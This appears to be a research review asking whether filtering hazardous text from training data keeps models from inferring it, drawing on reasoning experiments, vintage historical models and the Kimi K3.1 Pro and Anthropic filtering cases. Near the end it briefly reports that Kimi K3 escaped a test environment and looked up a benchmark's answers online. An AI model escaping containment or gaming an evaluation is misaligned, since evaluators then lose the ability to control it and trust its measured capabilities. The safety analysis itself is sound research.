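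Grammar offers a rare test with real text. Patil and colleagues (2024) removed sentences containing a particular construction from the training data and found that models could still learn the construction from the rest. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the sentences responsible, using a method that estimates how much the model's error on a grammar test would rise if a sentence were missing from a corpus of *N* sentences:

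rise in error ≈ (1/*N*) · *q*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*

The vector *g* describes how the loss on the sentence changes as the parameters shift, and *q* does the same for the error on the grammar test. The matrix *H* corrects for the curvature of the training loss. If *g* and *q* point in similar directions, learning to predict the sentence also improves the model's grammar.

For each of 15 constructions, Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it, about 2.5% of their Wikipedia corpus, and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than random ones did, but they partly matched the construction's structure 4.7 times as often, so filtering by a list of forbidden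 words would miss hints of this kind.

The result is only somewhat alarming, because hints about weapons are presumably much rarer than grammatical hints, which are everywhere. The method could also help a developer remove hints, but it requires a model trained on the unfiltered corpus and a good set of test questions. It also removes a lot of text, 60,000 sentences, for a median drop of 12 points.

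In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied inference in pretraining by training models from scratch on artificial networks of facts with some links missing. If a network contains the facts that A is B's father and B is C's father, a model can infer the missing fact that A is C's grandfather. The models weren't given the rules, so they had to learn them from examples elsewhere in the network.

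Wang and colleagues found that bigger models were not always better at this. With enough training, the data determined the best achievable performance, and the smallest model that reached it followed a simple law:

parameters needed ≈ search entropy in bits / 0.008

Search entropy measures the uncertainty in following links through the network. A network with a million bits of search entropy would need a model with about 125 million parameters. Larger models could match that model's performance but didn't improve on it, and some got worse if training went on too long. If this holds for ordinary text, there is a limit to what a bigger model can infer from the same corpus. That is far from certain, because the experiments used small models and tidy triples of facts.

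### Combining two facts in one step

Many excluded facts could be inferred from two retained facts that no document puts together. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models can make such inferences, using facts about invented people. One document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, on such facts and asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models could recall each fact separately but answered at chance when they had to reply immediately.

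Models were better at combining two facts when both had appeared in the same training document, which suggests that filtering should focus particularly on texts that contain the relevant facts together. Models could also sometimes combine an invented fact with one from pretraining, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language and the name of that language's real creator.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from how a model represents the linking entity, here Hay. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output from the marriage fact and to use "Hay" as an input from the birthplace fact. When it answers immediately, it never writes the name, so it may be unable to turn the output into an input. Another possible explanation is that a model runs through its layers in a fixed order, and the fact needed last might be stored in an earlier layer than the fact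 needed first. The team forced the facts into the right order, but this didn't help.

Fine-tuning might have caused this result, so in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) put the facts into pretraining. They invented 100,000 people with birthdays, employers, friends and enemies. The corpus contained separate facts about everyone, but it included combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, for only some of the people. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) ran a similar test with two artificial worlds, only one of which had combined facts in the training data.

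Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested commercial models on real facts. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. The table shows how often models in these studies answered two-step questions correctly without writing out reasoning.

| Study | Facts to combine | Correct |
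|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues | Two invented facts from separate documents | Chance level |
| Balesni and colleagues | One invented fact and one from pretraining | About 20% |
| Karmim and colleagues | Facts about people who also appeared in combined facts | Up to 78% |
| Karmim and colleagues | Facts about people who never appeared in combined facts | At most 2% |
| Zhang and Chen, standard designs | Facts from the world without combined facts | At most 1.2% |
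| Greenblatt, GPT-4 | Two real facts | 9.7% |
| Greenblatt, Gemini 3 Pro | Two real facts | 60% |

The small models in the controlled studies seem to have learned to combine facts about particular people or things, but not to apply that skill to others. That would help filtering, because a filter that removes a subject also removes most of the text that combines facts about it. Karmim and colleagues tested models with 124 million to 774 million parameters and found that size made no difference. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found barely any two-step reasoning even in models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of pretraining, although the prompt contained all the facts. The best models scored about 50% on a question where guessing scores 33%, and they lost most of that lead when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

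But Greenblatt's results make it unwise to rely on this weakness in large models. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of three-step questions, though every model Greenblatt tested failed on four-step questions. Listing the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gives a model more room to compute without stating its reasoning, raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-step score from 46% to 60%. There is a small chance that Gemini 3 Pro sometimes used hidden reasoning, since users can't switch its reasoning off. The facts had also appeared many times in the models' pretraining data, and Greenblatt could not rule out that a few of the combinations had too. Obscure facts from a filtered subject would probably be harder to combine. When Greenblatt used better-known facts, Claude Opus 4 improved from 31% to 52%, although Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse.

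The weakness may also depend on current designs. Zhang and Chen built a small model that processes each question twice and feeds its intermediate answer into the second pass as if it were a word in the text. When they trained it only to predict final answers, two of three versions correctly answered nearly all the questions that standard designs had failed. With ordinary training on every token, the best version peaked at 78% on average and then declined, although it still recalled the separate facts. A better design could therefore remove a weakness that currently makes filtering more effective.

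### Written reasoning

Users can get around the problem more simply by letting the model write out its steps. Every model Balesni and colleagues tested could combine the invented facts with high accuracy once it wrote down the linking name. A developer should therefore assume that a model can combine two facts if it has learned both and something prompts it to recall them together.

The hidden-city experiment didn't allow written reasoning, so its 56% may understate what a fine-tuned model could do with it. A model that suspected Ankara might recall a few distances and check them against both Turkish cities. But recalling those hints is hard if each appeared only once.

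Putting the documents in the prompt avoids that difficulty. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash facts about invented categories, such as "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony", and tested whether it could conclude that gruds are rony. The model generally did better with the facts in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them. In one test of reversed statements, the training data gave a celebrity's name before the description, and the question asked for the name. The model scored near zero after fine-tuning and almost perfectly with the facts in the prompt.

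This appears to contradict Treutlein and colleagues, whose models learned more from fine-tuning than from the prompt, but the tasks differ. Training on thousands of distances moves the parameters towards encoding the same location, whereas a syllogism requires a logical step that training on the text may never reward. Treutlein and colleagues also chose tasks to demonstrate out-of-context reasoning and did not try to get the best results from prompts.

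Lampinen and colleagues then had a model read the training documents in its prompt and write down what followed from them. Adding these conclusions to the fine-tuning data greatly improved the results, often beyond those from the prompt alone. If a developer filters a corpus and then has a model generate synthetic data by drawing connections between the remaining documents, the model could write an excluded fact back in, so the developer should filter its output too.

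A user can also give the model observations and let it supply the background knowledge. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, then showed it sample answers and asked for its own name. After seeing German answers, it often named Pangolin, the German-speaking bot. It did poorly with a bot that gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and seeing words that began with vowels made it less likely to name the bot that favoured such words.

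### Which excluded facts are at risk

The excluded facts most at risk of being recovered have short answers that the model has already learned as possibilities, and many retained documents bear on them. For example, a filter gives little protection if it deletes the name of a place, person or organisation but keeps thousands of descriptions of it. Simple numerical relationships are also at risk if the corpus contains plenty of examples, as are facts that follow from two well-known ones, at least when the model can write out its reasoning.

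Arbitrary facts are much harder to recover, provided that the filter removes the hints as well as the statement. If the training data had contained no distances or directions, a model could not have connected City 50337 with Paris by reasoning. Facts about obscure things are harder to recover than facts about famous ones, as the Ankara result showed, but a stronger model might weigh the evidence better than GPT-3.5 did.

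None of these experiments required a model to recover a long, unfamiliar procedure. GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. A model trained without an excluded procedure would have to work out many parts, and its errors would accumulate, although a knowledgeable user could correct some of them.

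## Testing inference with models trained only on older texts

Invented facts such as the location of City 50337 allow a clean experiment, but working them out isn't much like doing science. Old texts offer a more realistic test. If a model is trained only on texts written up to 1930, its training data contains nothing about the neutron, nylon or the Second World War. Every discovery made since then is excluded material, so researchers can ask the model about one and compare its answer with what is now known.

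Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested the best-known version of this test, which is to train a model on texts up to 1911 and see whether it can discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes a form of the test in which the system would receive only pre-relativity observations and some consistency requirements. Researchers would then judge whether it had invented principles similar to Einstein's.

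According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a current model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. Researchers therefore have to train a model from scratch on old text. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, calls such models "vintage" language models.

A cutoff date also removes much more than a hazard filter does, because it excludes later work in every subject, including the vocabulary, instruments and related results that would make a discovery easier. A model filtered for dangerous biology keeps nearly all of modern science. Vintage models usually have more to infer, so even if one fails to reach a later fact, a filtered model might still reach a hazardous one.

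### talkie and its modern twin

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, presented the largest vintage model they knew of. The model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright had expired on everything up to then. For comparison, they trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages.

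To check the cutoff, the team measured how improbable talkie found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

A byte is roughly one letter of English. If surprise rises from 1.0 to 1.2 bits per byte, a description of 100 bytes becomes about a million (2²⁰) times less probable. Surprise rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

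This shows that the cutoff more or less works, but it is weak evidence about inference. Events of the 1930s may have been less surprising to talkie than those of the 1950s because the model could partly predict them. A simpler explanation is that many of the people and institutions in the news in 1935 had already been in the news in 1929.

A test of programming comes closer to inference. Neither digital computers nor the programming language Python existed in 1930. The team gave vintage models of several sizes a few sample Python functions in the prompt, then allowed them 100 attempts at each of a set of standard programming problems. The vintage models did far worse than modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to a sample program.

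In the best example, the prompt contained a function for a simple cipher that moves each letter of a message five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as evidence that the model understands inverse functions. Luck may also have contributed, because a model that makes the right change in only 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of making it at least once in 100 attempts.

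On tests of factual knowledge, talkie scored lower than its twin. When the team dropped questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap roughly halved. Much of talkie's deficit therefore came from not having read later material, and it evidently didn't make up for that gap by inference.

The other half of the gap comes from errors in the training text. Every text from before 1931 began on paper, and the software that transcribes old pages makes many mistakes. In one comparison, models trained on raw machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The twin is therefore a rougher comparison than EleutherAI's unfiltered model. On basic language understanding and arithmetic, talkie and its twin scored about the same.

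### When a leak looks like inference

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three laws from his New Deal. It also had some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The team had screened the corpus for anachronisms, but some later text got through. Such text typically comes from modern documents with the wrong date, or from old books with a recent introduction or footnotes.

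Talkie could have guessed Roosevelt's name from older texts, because he was governor of New York in 1930 and a plausible future president. The titles of the laws must have come from later texts, because they are arbitrary and could not have been inferred from older newspapers. Talkie dated two of the three laws to 1935, although Congress passed both in 1933, but these errors don't suggest inference, since models often reproduce rare facts inaccurately.

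A few leaks can ruin the experiment if real inference is rare. Suppose a model can infer one in every 1,000 later facts, and another five in every 1,000 leaked into its training data. Five out of six correct answers would then come from leaks, even though 99.5% of the later facts never leaked.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to measure leakage directly. Their 7.24-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events from before and after each model's cutoff. The strict score requires the right year and correct information that wasn't in the question, while the lenient score ignores the year. The figures below are for versions trained to answer questions.

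| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, lenient | Later events, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

A model that retains little of its training text will also reproduce few of its leaks, so low scores on later events are limited evidence that a corpus is clean. Talkie gave a correct answer for about half of the earlier events. If its correct answers on later events all came from leaks, and it retained those as well as it retained earlier events, its corpus would cover about 1.7% of the later events. The true share could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an earlier one. It could also be lower, because some of the nine or so correct answers on later events may have been guesses from the wording of the question.

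The team traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to misdated journals. Library catalogues often date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of some old journals had been included as texts from before 1914. Tracing an answer to a document is the most convincing way to show that the model didn't infer it, but failing to find such a document is much weaker evidence that it did.

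### A Chinese model and its hidden footnotes

Dating texts is even harder in classical Chinese. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model with 983 million parameters, trained on 12,262 books, whose training texts were meant to stop at 1840. The open collections often give no date, so Liu at first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This produced a corpus that mostly ended in 1644 but also contained twentieth-century writing. For example, it included the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, because the program matched his surname to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century.

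A single prompt exposed the mistake. Chinese books traditionally dated events by the name of the emperor's reign. Liu gave the model a list of reign names up to the one in use in 1840, and its most probable next character was the first character of the following reign's name, which dates from after the cutoff. Reign names work well for detecting leaks because the next one can't be inferred from earlier ones. After Liu re-dated and cleaned the corpus, the same character fell to 203rd.

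Liu then searched the cleaned corpus for later writing, using signs that the cleaning rules had not checked for. At least four books seemed to date from after 1840, and one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of the tests on the model would have revealed these books or notes. Similarly, a developer who audits a filter with the filter's own list of terms can confirm that the filter ran but won't find the material it missed.

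Liu's work also helps to explain what surprise measures. The test used histories that scholars compiled after 1840, and divided the model's surprise by that of a modern model reading the same text:

relative rise = (surprise ratio for events after 1840) / (surprise ratio for events up to 1820) = 1.326 / 0.958 ≈ 1.38

For modern general-purpose models, the figure was about 1.00. Liu then trained two smaller models that differed only in whether their corpus included an extra 34 million characters, mostly court records and books from after 1840. The additions made up less than 3% of the text but lowered the relative rise from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models began to diverge in the 1820s, when the added court records begin. Surprise therefore depends heavily on a model's training sources, and a low value is not a sign of foresight.

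### Attempts to rediscover modern physics

In *Machina Mirabilis*, Michael Hla took up the challenge of rediscovering modern physics with models whose training data ends at the beginning of the twentieth century. According to its model card, *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers published before 1905. That year, Einstein published special relativity and proposed that light consists of packets of energy, now called photons. The training data covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, which were important starting points for Einstein, but not relativity or the photon.

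Hla also trained a version that stops at 1900. Another model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, describes the model's training: general pretraining, more training on old physics texts, practice in following instructions, and finally reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) aimed at discovery. According to the card, the standard GPT-1900 had read some text from after 1900. Planck introduced the quantum in December 1900, so if the standard model suggested that energy comes in packets, nobody could be sure it hadn't read the idea. Hla therefore started the physics training from a separate base model without the later text.

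Neither card reports that a model rediscovered relativity or quantum theory. Levine and colleagues have suggested other targets, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but they have not published results for these.

Reinforcement learning can also leak modern knowledge more subtly, because a judge who knows modern physics will tend to reward answers that point towards it. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to judge how well talkie followed instructions, and a smaller version of talkie came out of this training speaking in "listicles", the numbered lists typical of modern websites. Hints about modern physics might spread the same way. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues avoided this by building every example answer in the instruction data from the words of an old document.

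The questions can also give away part of the answer. Someone who gives a model only the five observations that led to a theory, and leaves out the thousands that didn't, has already selected the relevant evidence for it. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also suggests a test that avoids leaks from history, in which researchers invent a world with hidden laws and ask a system to find them.

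### How much a small model's failure shows

Vintage models have trouble even with material they have read, so they were unlikely to discover relativity, and these results don't show that filtering prevents inference. As the table above shows, TypewriterLM gave a fully correct answer for about one in 16 events from before its cutoff. On the harder part of a school science test, where guessing would score about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, scored 51.6%.

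*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found a similar gap. Recent reasoning models scored above 90% on its knowledge and fill-in questions, but talkie seemed to have difficulty with even the fill-in questions. The fill-in questions concern the period talkie's training data covers, so a lack of suitable texts can't fully explain the gap.

Models trained only on older texts score lower partly because the tests are written in modern English, which can make them look less capable than they are. Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday scenes from a common-sense test in the style of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The change in style closed only part of the gap between the two models.

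A larger vintage model would make failures more informative. Levine and colleagues planned to release one comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, in the summer of 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest models of its kind, Liu's October paper cites only that version, and the project's website still describes the larger model as a plan. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT. That model would still be far behind those of late 2026, and the amount of text written before 1931 is fixed.

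A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. If a small vintage model derived a later discovery from a demonstrably clean corpus, larger filtered models could presumably make similar inferences. If it failed, the most likely explanation would be that the model is weak. A fairer measure would compare the model's success on later discoveries with its success on equally difficult problems from its own period.

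### A new proof of an old conjecture

Frontier models provide a different kind of evidence because they can be asked for results that nobody has yet found. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for arguments that a computer can check. The next day, independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and confirmed that every step was valid.

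No leak can explain this result, because no document contained a proof that Claude could have memorized. It is a much stronger demonstration of inference than anything a vintage model has done. But according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. For data filtering, the closest parallel is an expert working with a strong model, not a novice asking a single question.

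The proof also shows that the answer to a question can be far from anything in the training data even when the data contains everything needed to reach it. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that Lean checks whether each step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. A mathematician needs no new observations. The axioms already settled the Riemann hypothesis, but deriving the answer from them required an enormous amount of work.

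Laboratory facts often lack this property. In 1986, physicists discovered that certain ceramics conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than theorists had expected. A model trained on everything published up to 1985 could have speculated that such materials existed, but it could not have proved it without someone making the ceramic and cooling it down.

Checking guesses is also much slower in a laboratory than on a computer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. At one success in 10,000 attempts, a computer that checks 100 a second would typically need under two minutes, while a laboratory that runs one experiment a day would need about 27 years. Breen (2026) similarly observes in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* that models do best on historical puzzles when the data is already accessible and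 a possible solution can be clearly proved or disproved.

The boundary doesn't fall exactly between mathematics and everything else. Much of software resembles mathematics, because a computer can run a program and show whether it works. Some cases in physics fall in between. Astronomers knew before 1911 that Mercury's orbit deviated slightly from Newton's predictions, so a model could in principle have derived general relativity and checked it against that deviation. But confirming that the sun bends starlight by the amount Einstein predicted took an expedition to photograph an eclipse in 1919. Uzunoglu and colleagues, whose bounds on discovery rest on plausible guesses, also doubt that discoveries divide neatly into arbitrary and systematic facts.

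### The novelty horizon

Some researchers think that language models cannot make real discoveries at all. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue that a task lies beyond a model's reach if it meets any of three conditions:

- It requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every example. If the examples are temperatures between 10°C and 30°C, 20°C lies inside it and 40°C outside.
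- It requires causal reasoning that the correlations in the training data don't capture.
- It requires information from after the training data ends.

To test this, the team asked a language model for measurements from a short circuit whose voltage was limited by diodes, a setup textbooks seldom cover. They compared data from the real circuit with data from scripts the model wrote, some from the basic settings and others after reading the full procedure. In the generated data, voltage, current and resistance agreed with Ohm's law to within about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is computer rounding error. In the real data, where instruments measured each quantity separately, the discrepancy was about 0.006 ohms. Even with the full procedure, the model placed all its data below 0.3 volts, where the circuit behaves linearly, while the real data extended beyond that range.

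Kimuya and colleagues conclude that the limit is built into this type of model and that better prompts can't remove it. The Riemann proof is hard to reconcile with such a broad claim. Nobody had written the proof when Claude's training data ended, so Claude did more than repeat known results. If the proof counts as inside the horizon because it follows from axioms in the training data, then so does everything else that logically follows from the retained material, and the horizon offers no protection against the kind of inference that worries developers. Even if the credit belongs to Alpöge and the proof checker, the people who might misuse a filtered model can bring their own expertise and software.

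The convex hull of the training data is also a poor dividing line. Extrapolation is easy to identify with a single feature, such as temperature, but describing a text might take thousands of features. In that many dimensions, a new point typically falls outside the hull of even billions of examples. Models answer ordinary new questions every day, so being outside the hull can't be what stops them from answering others.

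The circuit experiment supports a narrower claim, that a model can't supply measurements nobody has given it. Placing the data in the wrong voltage range is a failure of physical reasoning, though a test of one circuit doesn't show that every model would repeat it. The missing noise is weaker evidence, because the exact errors of a particular sensor are almost arbitrary, and a physicist who had never used that sensor couldn't have supplied them either.

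## How exclusion has fared in large and specialised models

Researchers can control what a model reads by training it on text about invented cities or on century-old newspapers, but nobody would turn to such a model for help with a weapon. Developers have also tried excluding hazardous material from the training of models that people use. The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed hacking material from part of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model remained very good at hacking. Anthropic found that removing text about chemical and biological weapons made little difference to its models' capabilities. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out a large group of viruses, but researchers later got weak predictions about such viruses from it. Some of the capability remained in each case, and it is difficult to establish why.

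### Telling inference from leftover data

A capability can survive filtering through missed documents, inference or clues in the test, and a better filter only helps with missed documents. One way to find out which is responsible is to train several models with increasingly strict filters. Let *I* be the share of the capability that a model can reach without reading any excluded document, and *L* the share of the rest that it learns from documents the filter missed. Then, if the test gives nothing away:

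surviving share = *I* + (1 − *I*) × *L*

A perfect filter would make *L* zero and leave only *I*. As an invented example, suppose three filters miss 20%, 10% and 5% of the target documents, and 60%, 50% and 45% of the capability survives. The surviving share falls by one point for each extra point of documents caught, so a straight line through the results reaches 40% when the filter misses nothing. On this reading, the model can infer that 40% of the capability.

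The assumption of a straight line may fail for large models. If a model needs only a few copies of a fact to learn it, *L* will stay high until the filter catches nearly every copy, then drop sharply. A line drawn through the earlier results would then overstate inference.

Other changes to the experiment can check the answer:

| Change to the experiment | If leftover data explains the survival | If inference explains it |
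|---|---|---|
| Catch more of the target documents | Score falls towards chance | Score levels off above chance |
| Ask only about arbitrary facts | Score stays well above chance | Score falls towards chance |
| Give the model more time to reason | Little change | Score rises |
| Remove related harmless material, but leave missed documents in | Little change | Score falls |

These patterns are only tendencies. For example, more time can help a model recall something it only partly learned. But several of the patterns together would make a strong case, especially if an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data were given the same tests.

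None of the three cases reports a full set of comparisons. Moonshot tested an otherwise identical model without the filter, but published results for only one filter strength. Anthropic compared narrow and broad filters but gave no scores. Researchers testing Evo 2 compared it with a different kind of model rather than an unfiltered version of itself.

### Hacking: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models EleutherAI trained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, it scored 65.7%, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot announced the model in October 2026 and now offers it for download on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, on a page titled *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

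Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises Moonshot's explanation of how the model gained hacking skills that the company had not set out to teach. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as post-training grew. Moonshot traced this to security writing in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning exercises. Mid-training data is a selected body of text used to train a model between pretraining and post-training. Moonshot removed the security writing and tasks but kept the ordinary programming material.

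The company then compared the result with a version trained without these cuts. Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, describes the test, which uses real software flaws. For each task, the model gets a program, its source code and a short hint, and has to take control of the program in an isolated environment. It has up to three attempts, with no tight limit on time or output length. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports scores for four models. The last column of the table is calculated from those scores.

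| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The test requires taking over a program rather than choosing from a list of options, so guessing would score close to zero. The released model scored 81.0 and the uncut version 90.5, so the surviving share is about 90%, compared with about two thirds in Anthropic's published experiment with weapons knowledge. The released model improved on its predecessor by 47.7 points and the uncut version by 57.2, so about 83% of the improvement survived.

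Even these figures may overstate the filter's effect, because the test looks very small. All four scores correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 21, and no smaller number of tasks fits them. A test with 42 or 63 tasks would also fit, but it would be quite a coincidence for every score to land on a multiple of 1/21. If there were 21 tasks, the filtered model completed two fewer, a gap that chance could easily produce. Treating the two scores as independent samples puts the surviving share anywhere from about 70% to 100%. The jump from 7 tasks to 17 between Kimi K3 and its successor is much too big to explain by chance.

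The test's format could also hide a real effect. The uncut version solved nearly everything, so the test can't show how the two versions would compare on harder problems. Allowing three attempts also narrows the gap. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the uncut version's 90.5% success rate within three attempts would mean 54% per attempt, and the cut version's 81.0% would mean 43%. The cut version would then keep about 78% of the uncut version's success rate per attempt. But someone who wants to misuse the model can usually try again, so the three-attempt score is closer to the real danger.

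AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of avoiding open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is more modest than making the model ignorant of hacking. On Moonshot's figures, the cuts moved the model's score from just above that of DeepSeek's model to just below it. That meets the aim among the open models in the table, but if the test has 21 tasks, the ranking depends on a single task in each case.

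### Why the hacking skill survived

Leftover data may be part of the explanation. AsiaOne describes the removal as covering the "training corpus", but Maier's more detailed account places it in mid-training, which comes after pretraining. Any security writing in the pretraining corpus would still have shaped the released model's parameters.

Leftovers from pretraining can't explain the rise from 33% to 81%, though, because both models were built on the same pretraining. Something in the later stages raised the score by nearly 48 points even after Moonshot had cut the security material from them. The filter probably missed some of that material, but what it removed accounted for only 9.5 points, so it would be odd if the rest accounted for five times as much. That could happen only if the first few examples teach a model far more than all the later ones.

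The better explanation is that ordinary programming practice teaches most of what hacking requires. Antipov reports that Moonshot also concluded that better programming, better bug-finding and the ability to carry out longer sequences of actions improve hacking even without special training. Tracing why a program crashes, for example, is much of the work of exploiting the crash. In Eisner's terms, Moonshot excluded hacking as a subject but still taught the way of thinking it requires.

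The test also makes factual knowledge less important than it is in a biology exam. The model is given the source code and a hint, so it can learn much of what it needs by reading. It also has no tight time limit, so, like the Livermore physicists, it can keep trying ideas until one works. The result is therefore a poor guide to how filtering would work in a subject where the model can't find the missing facts in the materials it is given.

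Moonshot could learn more by comparing four versions of the model: one unfiltered, one with only the text removed, one with only the exercises removed, and one with both removed. This would show whether reading or practice matters more. Filtering the pretraining data too would test whether leftover knowledge from that stage affects the results. The company could also vary how long the models have to think. If the filtered model rebuilds missing techniques as it works, it should catch up with the unfiltered one when given more time.

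UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, covered Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Running the same evaluation on Kimi K3.1 Pro would show whether its improvement extends beyond Moonshot's own tasks, but measuring the filter's effect would also require testing the unfiltered version.

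Moonshot could hardly publish the uncut version without defeating the purpose of the cuts, but it could let a government body test that version on the company's servers. The testers would need to isolate the model carefully, because if it could get online, it could look up the solution to a published flaw instead of inferring it. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online.

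### Chemistry and biology: Anthropic's narrow and broad filters

Anthropic's case against relying on filtering comes from a short post on X by Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at the company. He acknowledged that a model that doesn't know about a dangerous subject is appealing, since even a thief who stole the weights would not get the knowledge. But when Anthropic removed only information directly related to chemical and biological weapons, the effect on its models' capabilities in those fields was relatively small. Broader filtering had mixed results.

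Wei accepted that more research might have improved filtering. But he expected that Anthropic would have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry from the training data to make a model truly unhelpful to a weapon-maker, and that this would make the model much less useful to scientists. He also worried that models would increasingly look things up for themselves. Anthropic chose instead to rely on classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Wei still thought filtering might suit subjects with few legitimate uses.

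O'Brien, one of the lead researchers on the EleutherAI experiment, welcomed the post but wanted much more detail before changing his mind. He asked how much hazardous knowledge the models had lost compared with an unfiltered baseline, and how much related harmless knowledge they had lost too. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages of review, and whether it had tested the models with textbook questions or with long practical tasks written by experts. He also asked whether the company had run these experiments at all or extrapolated from simpler ones.

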